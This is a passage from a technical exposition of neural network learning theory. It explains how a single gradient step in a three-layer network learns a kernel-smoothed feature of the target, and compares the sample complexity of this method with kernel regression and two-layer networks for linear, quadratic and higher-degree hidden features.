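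The symbol φ without a subscript stands for this function from here on, while the eigenfunctions φ_i keep their subscripts. The bracket is the average of σ(v·x_i)σ(v·x) over the m random neurons, which converges to K(x_i,x) as m grows. So for a wide first layer

φ(x) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i y_i K(x_i,x),

an average of the labels weighted by the similarity of each training input to x. As n grows too, this average converges to E_{x′∼ν}[K(x,x′)f*(x′)], which is (Tf*)(x).

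This matches the two-step form of T. The entries of (1/n) Σ_i y_i h(x_i) are sample estimates of the correlations c(v_1), …, c(v_m) from the first step of T. The gradient step stores these estimates in the middle weights, and evaluating the network on a new input then carries out the second step of T.

Kernel regression also predicts with a weighted sum of the K(x_i,x), but its weights are (H + λI)⁻¹y. When the penalty λ is very large, H hardly matters and the weights are close to y/λ, so the prediction is roughly proportional to φ. A two-layer network with frozen random neurons makes the same prediction, up to scale, after a very short training time t, because 1 − e^{−μt} is then about μt. Only further training can correct the weak components of φ in that network. The three-layer network passes φ through another layer of ReLUs, which can turn it into a different function.

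Starting from w_j = 0 also makes the separation into stages less artificial. The directions v_i affect the output only through the middle weights, so the gradient of v_i is zero at the first step. If the labels average to zero and the initial output is zero, the gradients of a_j and b_j are also zero. One ordinary gradient step on all the weights would then change only the middle weights, as in stage one.

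*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that in networks with many layers but no activation function, the output at initialization also tends to zero as the width grows. The first gradient then depends on the labels and hardly at all on the network's predictions.

The same average of labels times features appears in deeper networks. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* analyses networks trained one layer at a time from very small weights, with smooth activation functions. The largest part of each early update points along (1/n) Σ_i y_i z(x_i), where z lists the previous layer's outputs. The next-largest part comes from multiplying the neuron's current weights by the label-weighted operator, the average of y_i z(x_i)z(x_i)ᵀ. This part is zero if the weights start at zero, which is one reason the network of Nichani and colleagues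 recovers only one feature. Fu and colleagues start the middle weights at small random values and use an activation function that is quadratic near zero, so one step can recover several features.

### Fitting a curve to the learned feature

After stage one, an active neuron computes max(0, s_jz + b_j), where z = ηφ(x) and s_j is the neuron's initial sign. The network is a weighted sum of these outputs, so it depends on x only through the number z. Stage two is therefore a random feature model with one-dimensional input, however large d is.

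The step size η is about 1/‖Tf*‖, up to logarithmic factors, which spreads z over much of the interval from −1 to 1 while keeping it inside. On that interval, the network can approximate any curve q(z) with a bounded second derivative, and the proof gives the weights explicitly. A neuron with a positive sign bends at z = −b_j, and one with a negative sign bends at z = b_j. Since a sum of ReLUs curves only where its neurons bend, each neuron gets an output weight proportional to q″ at its bend, divided by the density of offsets there. This reproduces q except for an added straight line.

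Neurons with offsets between 1 and 2 supply the missing line. They don't bend when z is between −1 and 1, so a neuron with a positive sign computes b + z and one with a negative sign computes b − z. Their sum is the constant 2b and their difference is 2z. The random signs also matter for the bends. If all signs were positive, no active neuron would bend at a positive z, and the network could only compute a straight line there.

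As in any random feature model, gradient descent finds suitable output weights from the data, without any formula for q.

The earlier example of ReLU neurons on the circle shows what this makes possible. The target was f* = cos θ + cos 3θ + cos 4θ, for which

Tf* = 0.0625 cos θ + 0.00045 cos 4θ.

The cos 3θ term is missing because its eigenvalue is zero. But if c = cos θ, then cos 3θ = 4c³ − 3c and cos 4θ = 8c⁴ − 8c² + 1, so

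f* = 8c⁴ + 4c³ − 8c² − 2c + 1.

Tf* increases steadily with c, so its value determines c and hence f*. Stage two can therefore recover the cos 3θ term even though stage one removed it completely.

If the target contains sin 3θ instead of cos 3θ, Tf* stays the same, because sin 3θ also has eigenvalue zero. But sin 3θ has opposite values at θ and −θ, where Tf* has equal values, so no function of Tf* captures any of it. A third of the target's squared length therefore cannot be learned from Tf*, however much data there is.

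### The main theorem

Let ‖q‖₁ be the largest value that |q| or |q′| takes between −1 and 1, and let ‖q‖₂ be the same with |q″| included. The target has ‖f*‖ ≤ 1, and ‖T‖ is the largest eigenvalue of T. With suitable step sizes and a suitable penalty, Nichani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the test error is at most of order

‖q(ηTf*) − f*‖² + ‖q‖₁²‖T‖/(n‖Tf*‖²) + ‖q‖₁²/(m‖Tf*‖) + ‖q‖₂²/M + (‖q‖₂² + 1)/√n,

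leaving out logarithmic factors. This holds for any curve q, as long as n is somewhat larger than ‖T‖/‖Tf*‖² and m somewhat larger than 1/‖Tf*‖.

The term ‖q(ηTf*) − f*‖² measures how far the target is from being a function of Tf*. Adding data or neurons does not reduce it. If f* = g(p(x)) and Tf* is proportional to the hidden feature p, the term is zero, because q can be the outer function g with its input rescaled.

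The term with ‖T‖/(n‖Tf*‖²) is the error from estimating Tf* from n examples. The coefficient of φ on the eigenfunction φ_i is μ_i times the sample average of yφ_i(x), whose standard error is about 1/√n. The squared errors therefore add up to about Σ_i μ_i²/n. This is at most ‖T‖ Σ_i μ_i/n, and Σ_i μ_i = E[K(x,x)] is a constant for typical activation functions. The estimate is useful once this error is small compared with ‖Tf*‖², which requires n to be well above ‖T‖/‖Tf*‖². The factor ‖q‖₁² appears because a steep curve magnifies errors in its input.

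On the circle, with 1,000 examples and unlimited first-layer neurons, the typical error of φ is 0.005, while the typical size of Tf* is 0.044. About 60% of the squared error is a constant shift of φ, which stage two can correct for by shifting q. The theorem gives a weaker guarantee than these numbers suggest. After scaling the target to length one, ‖T‖/‖Tf*‖² is about 80, but the factor ‖q‖₁² multiplies this by about 400, because q has a slope of about 20 at its steepest.

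The 2025 revision tightened this term. The original theorem used only the fact that the kernel is bounded, which gives a squared error of 1/n and a sample requirement of 1/‖Tf*‖². The revised proof uses the average of K(x,x′)² over the data, which multiplies both by ‖T‖. For plain ReLU neurons in high dimension, ‖T‖ is about 0.16 because of the constant function, so the new bound is about six times smaller. The improvement is much larger for activation functions with no constant or linear part, since ‖T‖ then shrinks as d grows.

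The term with m comes from having finitely many random neurons. φ is the average of c(v)σ(v·x) over m neurons, so its variance is roughly E_v[c(v)²]/m. The expectation E_v[c(v)²] equals ⟨f*,Tf*⟩, which is at most ‖Tf*‖ because ‖f*‖ ≤ 1. Dividing the variance by ‖Tf*‖² gives a relative error of at most roughly 1/(m‖Tf*‖).

The remaining terms are the error from fitting q with M middle neurons and n examples, and they depend on neither d nor the eigenvalues of T. The 1/√n term shrinks slowly, so an error of 0.01 requires more than 10,000 examples even if the hidden feature is already known. Fitting a smooth curve in one variable usually takes far fewer, so the slow rate is probably due more to the proof than to the network.

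### A target with a strong and a weak part

The standard bound for kernel regression requires n to be at least of order ⟨f*,T⁻¹f*⟩ = Σ_i f*_i²/μ_i, while the feature-learning bound has ‖Tf*‖² = Σ_i μ_i²f*_i² in the denominator.

Suppose a target of length one has half its squared length in an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 10⁻², the largest of T, and half in one with eigenvalue 10⁻⁶. For kernel regression the bound is ½·10² + ½·10⁶, or about 500,000 examples. For the learned feature, ‖Tf*‖² is about ½·10⁻⁴, so ‖T‖/‖Tf*‖² is about 10⁻²/(5×10⁻⁵) = 200. The table also gives these values for targets with less of their squared length in the first eigenfunction.

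| Share of f* in the strong part | Kernel regression | Learned feature, 2023 bound | Learned feature, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

When only 1% of the target is in the strong part, the 2023 bound is no smaller than kernel regression's, while the revised bound is still about 100 times smaller. The revised bound is inversely proportional to the strong part's share, so it also grows without limit as that share shrinks toward zero.

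These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the slope of q, and they compare upper bounds. Kernel regression can do much better than its bound, as the learning curves for quadratic targets showed. Proving that it needs more data requires a lower bound, such as the d^k result of Ghorbani and colleagues for rotation-invariant kernels on the sphere.

The saving also depends on how the two parts of the target are related. In the 50% case, the learned feature contains the weak eigenfunction at one ten-thousandth of the strong one's amplitude. Suppose z_1 and z_2 are independent Gaussian coordinates and the strong eigenfunction is h_1(z_1) = z_1. If the weak one is h_3(z_1), it can be calculated from the strong one, and stage two can learn both. If it is h_3(z_2), the strong part carries no information about it, so about half the squared error remains. More examples bring φ closer to Tf*,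 but the network still has to predict from that one number. Kernel regression would eventually learn both parts, so with enough data it would outperform the three-layer network trained this way.

*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) estimates the hidden feature by taking many gradient steps in the first stage, which amounts to kernel regression on f*. Each component with a large enough eigenvalue then approaches its full size in f*, whereas a single step leaves it multiplied by μ_i. The paper uses a somewhat different network, whose middle layer receives a single number. For quadratic hidden features, its bound on the number of examples is of order d², compared with d⁴ in the 2023 theorem for a single step.

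### The most correlated function of a given size

The learned feature can also be described without any reference to training. Among all functions g with kernel norm ‖g‖_K = 1, the one with the largest average product ⟨g,f*⟩ with the target is Tf*, rescaled to kernel norm 1. To prove this, write both functions in the eigenfunction basis and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

⟨g,f*⟩ = Σ_i (g_i/√μ_i)(√μ_i f*_i) ≤ ‖g‖_K · (Σ_i μ_i f*_i²)^{1/2}.

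The two sides are equal exactly when g_i/√μ_i is proportional to √μ_i f*_i, that is, when g_i is proportional to μ_i f*_i, the i-th coefficient of Tf*.

If the constraint were ‖g‖ = 1, the best choice would be f* itself. The kernel norm constraint instead favors eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. In the example with eigenvalues 10⁻² and 10⁻⁶, a function with kernel norm 1 has length 0.1 if it lies along the strong eigenfunction but only 0.001 if it lies along the weak one. Its average product with the target is 0.07 in the first case and 0.0007 in the second, so the best choice lies almost entirely along the strong eigenfunction.

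When the network's output is near zero, reducing the squared error mainly means increasing the average product of the output and the labels. A gradient step moves the weights in the direction that increases this average most for a given size of change. The kernel norm of a function measures the size of the weights needed to produce it, so the step also gives the largest increase for a given kernel norm.

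The property also holds exactly for finite samples. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018) proves that the largest value of Σ_i c_ig(x_i) over functions g of kernel norm at most 1 is the kernel norm of Σ_i c_iK(x_i,x). Setting c_i = y_i/n shows that the function most correlated with the training labels is (1/n) Σ_i y_iK(x_i,x), up to scale. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* proves the corresponding result for each layer of a deeper network, using the kernel defined by the previous layer's outputs.

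Statisticians use the same fact to find where two distributions differ. In *Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017), the witness function is the function of kernel norm 1 whose averages under the two distributions differ most. Up to scale, its value at x is the average similarity between x and samples from one distribution, minus the same average for the other. For a classification task with equal numbers of +1 and −1 labels, Tf* is half this difference, with the two classes as the distributions. The learned feature is therefore large and positive at x when x is, on average, much more similar to positive examples than to negative ones.

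### Conditions on the data and the training

The theorem allows many data distributions, but the data must have mean zero and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's in every direction. The first layer's activation function can grow no faster than a polynomial, and the labels have no noise.

The target and Tf* must not take rare values far larger than their typical size. For Tf*, the condition is that (E|Tf*|^r)^{1/r} is at most a constant times a fixed power of r times ‖Tf*‖, for every r from 1 to d. If Tf* were tiny for most inputs and enormous for a few, keeping the large values of the feature between −1 and 1 would require a small η, which would push the others close to zero. The revised proof also requires that, for nearly every x, the average of K(x,x′)² over x′ is at most a constant times its average over both x and x′. Uniform data on a sphere satisfy this because the average over x′ is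 the same for every x.

The theorem guarantees that good values of the step size η and the penalty exist, but the values in the proof depend on the unknown quantities ‖Tf*‖ and q. In their experiments, Nichani and colleagues choose both by trying many values on held-out data.

Using separate examples in the two stages simplifies the proof, since stage two can then treat φ as a fixed function, independent of that stage's data. The separation may not matter much in practice. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) trains three-layer networks on related targets and finds that neither sharing examples between layers nor resetting the later layers after training an earlier one makes a stark difference.

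The frozen first layer is a more serious restriction. The directions v_i have zero gradient at the first step, but once the middle weights are nonzero, ordinary training would start to move the v_i too. This would change the kernel, and therefore T, during training. Nichani and colleagues leave open what further features a network learns when both layers train together, and they expect the analysis to be very difficult.

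## The learned feature for linear, quadratic and higher-degree hidden features

Suppose the target has the form f*(x) = g(p(x)), where p is a hidden feature and g is an outer function of one variable. After one gradient step, the later layers can fit g only if Tf* is close to a multiple of p. Whether this holds depends on p, the data and the first layer's activation function σ.

### Linear hidden features

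Take f*(x) = g(w·x), where w is an unknown direction of length one and the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians. Nichani and colleagues use σ(z) = z in the first layer. The kernel is then the average of (v·x)(v·x′) over unit vectors v, which is x·x′/d, so

(Tf*)(x) = (1/d) x·E[x′f*(x′)].

Stein's lemma gives the vector E[x′f*(x′)]. For a standard Gaussian z the lemma states that E[z g(z)] = E[g′(z)]. This follows from integration by parts, because the derivative of e^{−z²/2} is −z e^{−z²/2}. The component of the vector along w is therefore E[g′(z)]. Along any perpendicular direction u, the number u·x′ has mean zero and is independent of w·x′, so the component is zero. The result is

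(Tf*)(x) = (c₁/d) w·x, with c₁ = E[g′(z)].

If c₁ is not zero, the learned feature is exactly proportional to the hidden one, however curved g is. Here ‖T‖ = 1/d and ‖Tf*‖ = |c₁|/d, so ‖T‖/‖Tf*‖² = d/c₁². About d examples are therefore enough, with about d neurons in the first layer. The unrevised 2023 bound, 1/‖Tf*‖², would put the number of examples at about d².

For example, if g(z) = z³, then c₁ = 3 and the average squared label is 15. The network estimates the direction w by (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, which has a component of about 3 along w and a sampling error with variance 15/n along each of the other d − 1 directions. With d = 100 and n = 1,500, the squared errors sum to about 1 and the squared signal is about 9, so the learned feature has a correlation of about 0.95 with w·x. Kernel regression with a rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn the same target.

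Two layers are enough to learn a linear hidden feature. With σ(z) = z, the first two layers together compute a linear function of x, so this network is a two-layer network with its inner weights written as a product. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Lee, 2025) proves that ordinary two-layer networks also need only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, even when the target depends on several directions. The proof assumes that the layers are trained one at a time and that g satisfies generic conditions. In the first stage, training acts as a power iteration on the inner weights, repeatedly multiplying them by a matrix and so amplifying their components along its leading eigenvectors. The paper finds that reaching the optimal sample complexity in this general setting takes more than a constant number of steps.

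### Quadratic hidden features

The extra layer becomes useful when the hidden feature is a quadratic p(x) = xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix. Let x be uniform on the sphere of radius √d. The trace of A only adds a constant to p on this sphere, so we can set it to zero. We also scale A so that p² averages to one, which makes the squared eigenvalues of A sum to (d+2)/(2d), or about ½ for large d.

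T multiplies the degree-k component of f*, written P_kf*, by μ_k. Two kinds of component are missing. The odd degrees vanish because f*(−x) = f*(x), and the constant vanishes if we first subtract the average label. This leaves

Tf* = μ_2P_2f* + μ_4P_4f* + …

The eigenvalue μ_k is at most of order d^{−k}, and for ReLU and most other activation functions μ_2 is exactly of order d⁻². The terms of degree 4 and higher are together at most of order d⁻⁴, so the learned feature is nearly proportional to the degree-2 component of the target.

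We still need to compare P_2f* with p. The function g(p(x)) generally has components of many degrees, and its degree-2 component could in principle be a very different quadratic from p.

### The approximate Stein lemma

We find P_2f* by averaging the product of f* with each quadratic harmonic. For p itself, this average is E[g(p)p], which would equal c₁ = E[g′(z)] by Stein's lemma if p were standard Gaussian. For a quadratic harmonic r orthogonal to p, the average is E[g(p)r], which would equal E[g(p)]·E[r] = 0 if r were independent of p. Under both assumptions, P_2f* = c₁p.

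Neither assumption holds exactly, but both nearly hold if A has many eigenvalues of similar size. In A's eigenvector coordinates, p is a sum of squares, Σ_i λ_i x_i², with the eigenvalues λ_i as weights. A sum of many small, nearly independent terms is close to Gaussian, as in the central limit theorem. Nichani and colleagues use ‖A‖, the largest absolute eigenvalue, to measure how evenly the weight is spread across the terms. At d = 100, ‖A‖ is about 0.07 if all the eigenvalues have the same absolute value, about 0.14 for a typical random symmetric matrix, and 0.5 if only two eigenvalues are nonzero. Their theorem requires ‖A‖ to go to zero slightly faster than a power of 1/log d.

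The size of a function's first and second derivatives bounds how far its distribution can be from Gaussian when its inputs are Gaussian. For p, this distance is at most of order ‖A‖, so p is nearly Gaussian when ‖A‖ is small. If the eigenvalues of B are all small too, every weighted sum of p and r = xᵀBx is close to Gaussian. The two variables are then approximately jointly Gaussian, so they are approximately independent if they are uncorrelated.

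A matrix B with large eigenvalues needs a separate argument, because r can then be something like x_1² − 1, which is far from Gaussian. Since the squared eigenvalues of B have a bounded sum, only a few of them can be large. Each contributes a term (u·x)² for a single direction u, and p hardly depends on any single direction, so it is nearly independent of u·x. The proof handles the few large eigenvalues in this way and the rest as before. Choosing the best cutoff between them gives

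‖P_2f* − c₁p‖ ≤ C‖A‖^{1/6} log d,

for some constant C, if the slope of g is at most 1.

This guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. Its bound on the squared test error includes a term of order ‖A‖^{1/3}, which more data cannot reduce. With ‖A‖ = 0.07, this term is about 0.41, ignoring constants and logarithms. For polynomials g of fixed degree, Nichani and colleagues improve it to ‖A‖², or about 0.005. They calculate P_2f* exactly as a combination of the quadratics with matrices A, A², A³ and so on, with their traces removed. When A's eigenvalues are small, the higher powers are much smaller than A itself.

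### A hidden feature with only two directions

For Gaussian data, we can easily calculate what happens without the spread condition. Let p = Σ_i λ_i h_2(z_i), where the z_i are independent standard Gaussian coordinates and the λ_i² sum to one, and let g(t) = t + t². Since c₁ = E[1 + 2z] = 1, the approximate lemma predicts that the degree-2 component of f* is p.

The true component contains an extra contribution from p². Products h_2(z_i)h_2(z_j) of two different coordinates have degree 4, so only the squares h_2(z_i)² matter. The average of h_2(z)³ is 2√2, so the degree-2 component of each square is 2√2 h_2(z_i), and the degree-2 component of f* is

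Σ_i (λ_i + 2√2 λ_i²) h_2(z_i).

For p = 0.8h_2(z_1) − 0.6h_2(z_2), the first weight becomes 0.8 + 1.81 = 2.61 and the second −0.6 + 1.02 = 0.42. The second weight has the wrong sign, and the resulting quadratic feature has a correlation of only 0.70 with p. More data cannot help, because the calculation already uses the exact component. No function of this feature can reproduce f*, because inputs with the same feature value can have different values of p.

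When the same feature is spread over 100 coordinates, with fifty weights of 0.113 and fifty of −0.085, the recovered weights are 0.149 and −0.064. The signs are now correct and the correlation is 0.97. In general, the squared errors in the weights sum to 8Σ_i λ_i⁴, which is at most eight times the largest λ_i², so the errors disappear as the feature spreads over more coordinates.

However, the two-direction example does not require a three-layer network. The target depends on x only through z_1 and z_2, and two-layer networks can learn targets that depend on few directions efficiently. When A has many nonzero eigenvalues, the target depends on just as many directions, and the existing guarantees for two-layer networks no longer give a useful bound.

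### How many examples a quadratic feature takes

The matrix A has about d²/2 free entries, so in general no method can learn p from far fewer than d² examples. How close one gradient step comes to this limit depends on σ.

For a generic σ, such as ReLU, ‖T‖ is a constant because the constant function has a large eigenvalue, while ‖Tf*‖ is of order d⁻². The ratio ‖T‖/‖Tf*‖² is therefore of order d⁴. If σ has no constant or linear term, the largest eigenvalue is μ_2, which is of order d⁻², and the ratio falls to order d². In both cases Nichani and colleagues require about d² random neurons, but the width of the middle layer need not grow as a power of d. Subtracting z/2 and a constant from ReLU removes the two terms and leaves |z|/2 minus its average.

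These terms matter even though the target has no constant or linear component. The network estimates each component from a finite sample, and T multiplies the errors in the constant and linear components by much larger eigenvalues than the one by which it multiplies p. The squared error in the degree-k part of φ is E[y²]N_kμ_k²/n, where N_k is the number of harmonics of degree k. The table gives the number of examples at which each part of the error is as large as the learned feature, for ReLU neurons, d = 100 and the target ReLU(p) minus its mean.

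| Part of the error | Examples needed | Growth with d |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 140 million | d⁴ |
| Linear | 3.5 million | d³ |
| Quadratic | 7,000 | d² |

The constant part is the easiest to avoid, since subtracting the sample's average label removes it. The linear part would still make the required resources grow as d³. Choosing a σ without constant or linear terms removes both errors.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian data, taking many gradient steps in the first stage also reduces the number of samples needed to order d². The linear part has a larger eigenvalue than the quadratic part, so training corrects the spurious linear part long before it finishes learning the quadratic part. Wang and colleagues attribute the d⁴ samples needed with a single step to the difficulty of detecting a signal of order d⁻² above sampling error.

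Wang and colleagues published before the 2025 revision, so their comparison uses the unrevised bound. With the revised bound, reaching d² does not require many steps, although many steps still help when σ has constant and linear terms. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* mistakenly swaps the two papers' results, attributing d⁴ to Wang and colleagues and the improvement to d² to Nichani and colleagues.

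For all three methods, the number of examples needed does not depend on the degree of g, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. By contrast, kernel regression with a rotation-invariant kernel needs about d^{2q} examples when g is a polynomial of degree q, or about d⁶ for a cubic g.

### Higher-degree hidden features

Wang and colleagues extend the result to hidden features of degree k. If g has degree q, their three-layer network needs about d^k examples, while kernel regression needs about d^{kq}. The exponent k applies when the error shrinks slowly as d grows. For a test error of about d^{−α}, with α between 0 and 1, the theorem's bound is d^{k+3α} examples. In terms of the error ε, this is d^k/ε³, so an error of 0.1 multiplies d^k by 1,000.

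The theorem does not cover every polynomial p. It requires Gaussian data and a feature of the form

p = (λ_1ψ_1 + … + λ_Lψ_L)/√L,

where L is of order d, the λ_i are bounded, and each ψ_i is a polynomial with only a degree-k component. Each ψ_i depends on at most k directions of its own, which are perpendicular to those of all the others. The sum h_3(x_1) + h_3(x_2) + … + h_3(x_d) qualifies after scaling, and so does x_1x_2x_3 + x_4x_5x_6 + …. The ψ_i are independent, so p is again a sum of many small independent terms.

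Expanding powers of p shows why P_kf* is close to c₁p. For g(t) = t³, p³ expands into products of three ψ's. A product of three different ψ's has degree 3k, so it has no degree-k component. A product ψ_iψ_j² with i ≠ j has a degree-k component that includes ψ_i, because ψ_j² averages to 1. For each i there are 3 such products for every j ≠ i, and together they contribute almost exactly 3p, which agrees with c₁ = E[3z²] = 3. The terms ψ_i³ are too few to matter when L is large.

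Even powers contribute little for the same reason. In p², the products of two different ψ's have degree 2k, and the squares ψ_i² add up to a constant plus a fluctuation of order 1/√d. Wang and colleagues prove that both the error in P_kf* ≈ c₁p and the components of f* with degree below k are of this order. The bound on the lower-degree components is needed because the first stage fits all degrees up to k, so a large lower-degree component would contaminate the learned feature. They conjecture that the result holds for other polynomials with only a degree-k component, as long as their distribution is close to Gaussian.

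A hidden feature of degree k can take far fewer than d^k examples to learn if it has structure of its own. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a quartic feature that is a quadratic function of d^ε intermediate features, each of which is a quadratic function of x. Learning it as an unstructured quartic would take about d⁴ examples. The intermediate features have only about d^{2+ε} coefficients in total, which suggests that about that many examples could be enough.

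Tabanelli and colleagues estimate the intermediate features with eigenvectors instead of gradient descent. They form the label-weighted operator for all quadratic functions of x, subtract a multiple of the identity, and take the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues as their estimates. They then repeat the procedure with those estimates as inputs. In tests with d between 80 and 140 and √d intermediate features, the test error fell near the predicted d^{2.5} examples, which is 100,000 at d = 100, compared with 100 million for d⁴. The prediction is still partly conjectural. They have proved that they can control the operator along the true features for ε below 1/3, but not that its leading eigenvectors recover those features.

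### A target that small two-layer networks cannot approximate

The sample counts so far are for a three-layer network and kernel regression, so a fully trained two-layer network might still do as well as the three-layer one. Nichani and colleagues conjecture that it cannot when g is a polynomial, and that the number of examples a two-layer network needs grows as a power of d whose exponent increases with the degree of g. They prove a stronger kind of separation for ReLU(xᵀAx) minus its mean, where half of A's eigenvalues are 1/√d and the other half are −1/√d.

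Let S be the d/2-dimensional subspace spanned by the eigenvectors of A with positive eigenvalues, and let x_S be the projection of x onto S. Then xᵀAx = (2|x_S|² − d)/√d. Apart from the constant, the target is zero if less than half of x's squared length lies in S, and otherwise it is proportional to the excess over half.

With about d⁴ examples or somewhat more, the three-layer network learns this function to within a squared error of order d^{−1/6}. Its middle layer has about d^{2/3} neurons and its first layer about d^{13/6}. For a two-layer network to reach a squared error of ε, either its width or its largest weight must be at least

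C₁ exp(C₂ ε^{−1/2} log(dε)),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the activation function. This holds for every setting of the weights, so it does not matter how the network was trained or on how many examples.

The proof adapts an earlier argument by Amit Daniely and resembles the counting argument for frozen neurons. After a suitable rotation, we can split x into two halves x₁ and x₂ such that xᵀAx = (2/√d) x₁·x₂. If the lengths of the halves are fixed, the target depends only on the dot product of two unit vectors, but a neuron depends on one weighted sum of the coordinates of x₁ and one of x₂. It therefore has very little overlap with the degree-k part of a function of the dot product, and the combined size of the neurons' outputs must be of order √N_k to reproduce that part. ReLU has a kink, so its high-degree parts shrink slowly. The parts above degree k have a squared size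 of order 1/k², so an error of ε requires degrees up to about 1/√ε.

Huge weights are not a practical solution because gradient descent with a stable step size changes the weights slowly. A two-layer network of polynomial width would need more than polynomially many steps to reach weights that large.

The separation is asymptotic, however. At the error of d^{−1/6} that the three-layer network reaches, the exponent in the lower bound grows as d^{1/12} log d, so the bound eventually exceeds any power of d. But d^{1/12} is only about 1.5 at d = 100 and reaches 10 at d = 10¹², so the theorem gives little information about networks of ordinary size. An earlier separation by Itay Safran and Jason Lee, for functions that indicate whether x lies outside a ball, had a similar limitation, since its guarantee for the deeper network required about d³⁶ examples.

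### Experiments on synthetic targets

Nichani and colleagues tested the two-stage algorithm on a linear hidden feature with a sigmoid outer function and on a quadratic hidden feature with a ReLU outer function. For the quadratic feature they tried two kinds of A, a random symmetric matrix and a projection onto a random d/2-dimensional subspace with its trace removed. They used the exact kernel in place of random neurons, which removes any error from finite width. In each case the test error approached zero as the correlation between the learned feature φ and the true feature p approached one.

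The projection is an especially favourable choice of A. Rotations within the subspace, or within its orthogonal complement, leave p unchanged, and multiples of p are the only quadratic harmonics with this symmetry. The degree-2 component of g(p) is therefore exactly a multiple of p for every g. The reported sample sizes exclude the 32,768 labelled validation examples used to tune the step size and penalty.

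These runs follow the theory closely by training one layer at a time, which practitioners rarely do. Two other experiments trained all layers together. In the first, Nichani and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum to train a two-layer network of width 2,048 and a three-layer network of width 256, each with roughly 70,000 parameters. The target was ReLU(xᵀAx) at d = 32, with a random symmetric A. On average over five random seeds, the three-layer network needed fewer examples to reach a given test error. The lower bound on two-layer networks is vacuous at this size, so it probably does not explain the difference.

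In the second, Wang and colleagues used the cubic feature p = Σ_i λ_i h_3(x_i), with each λ_i chosen at random to be 1/√d or −1/√d. The outer function was a multiple of t³, so the target had degree 9. They trained all the parameters together with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, for d = 16, 24, 32 and 40. For each d, the test error came close to zero with roughly d³ examples, or about 4,000 at d = 16 and 64,000 at d = 40. The correlation between the true p and the number passed to the second half of the network approached one as the number of examples rose past d³.

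The comparison with kernel regression is decisive because d⁹ is already about 70 billion at d = 16. The exponent 3 is less certain because d varies only by a factor of 2.5. The experiment also made the task somewhat easier for the network by using a first-layer activation function, z³, of the same degree as p, and an architecture that passes a single number between its two halves.

These runs show that the advantage over kernels and shallower networks doesn't depend on training one layer at a time. They don't show that jointly trained networks learn Tf*, because Wang and colleagues measured the correlation with p, and for features as spread out as theirs, p is nearly proportional to the degree-k component of the target. The two-direction example would distinguish the two better, since a network that learned only the degree-2 component would reach a correlation of 0.70 with p, while one that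 also adapted its inner weights could reach a higher one.

Training the inner weights can also reduce the number of examples needed to far below d^k. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* considers hidden features that depend on x only through d^ε linear combinations of its coordinates, with ε below 1. Its theorem for three-layer networks assumes that the layers are trained one at a time, starting with the first. Finding the linear combinations takes about d^{1+ε} examples, and learning a degree-k feature of them takes about d^{kε} more. For a cubic feature of √d combinations, both numbers are d^{1.5}, or 1,000 at d = 100, whereas a network with a frozen first layer would need about a million examples. In simulations where all layers were trained together, as is usual, the networks reduced the dimension in much the same way.

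Proofs for deeper networks still rely on training the layers separately. Ren, Dandi and Lee (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, note that most training results cover networks with only two or three layers. They prove that a deep convolutional network can efficiently learn data generated by a layered grammar, in which symbols at each level expand into groups of symbols at the next. The network is trained one layer at a time, and the proof holds when each intermediate layer receives a clean signal from the labels and the features it must learn are at least weakly identifiable.

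## When the learned feature is zero or incomplete

The guarantees for a hidden feature p all assume that the outer function g has a nonzero average slope, c₁ = E[g′(z)]. If c₁ = 0, the expected leading term of Tf*, a multiple of c₁p, vanishes. This happens with ordinary functions, including z³ − 3z and every even function.

### Outer functions with zero average slope

We first consider a linear hidden feature, f*(x) = g(w·x), and expand g = α_0h_0 + α_1h_1 + α_2h_2 + … in normalized Hermite polynomials. Stein's lemma gives c₁ = α_1. The information exponent of g is the smallest k ≥ 1 for which α_k is not zero. It is 1 for z³, 3 for z³ − 3z and at least 2 for any even function.

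If the information exponent is k and the first layer's activation function has a degree-k term, the largest useful part of Tf* is μ_kα_kh_k(w·x), where μ_k is of order d^{−k}. The ratio ‖T‖/‖Tf*‖² is of order d^k even if the activation function has no terms of lower degree. Changing the target from z³ to z³ − 3z raises the information exponent from 1 to 3, so at d = 100 the one-step method needs on the order of a million examples instead of a hundred.

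Training the inner weights reduces this cost but does not remove it. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced the information exponent to describe training that uses each example once. Suppose the network is a single neuron g(u·x) with |u| = 1, and let ρ = u·w. By the Hermite rule, the expected squared loss is

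2 Σ_k α_k²(1 − ρ^k).

A random u has ρ of about 1/√d, where the loss is almost flat if k is large. A step of size η raises ρ by about ηρ^{k−1}. The step also adds a random vector of length about η√d to u, so rescaling u to length one shrinks ρ by about η²dρ/2. For ρ to grow at the start, η must be below about d^{−k/2}. With that step size, ρ takes about d^{k−1} steps to grow noticeably if k is at least 3.

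Ben Arous and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed is of order d for k = 1 and k = 2, and d^{k−1} for k ≥ 3, up to logarithmic factors. For k ≥ 2, nearly all of these examples are used to reach a first noticeable correlation with w, and about d more are enough to finish. Their method rescales u after each step, but *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without this rescaling, also needs at least roughly d^{max(k−1,1)} steps.

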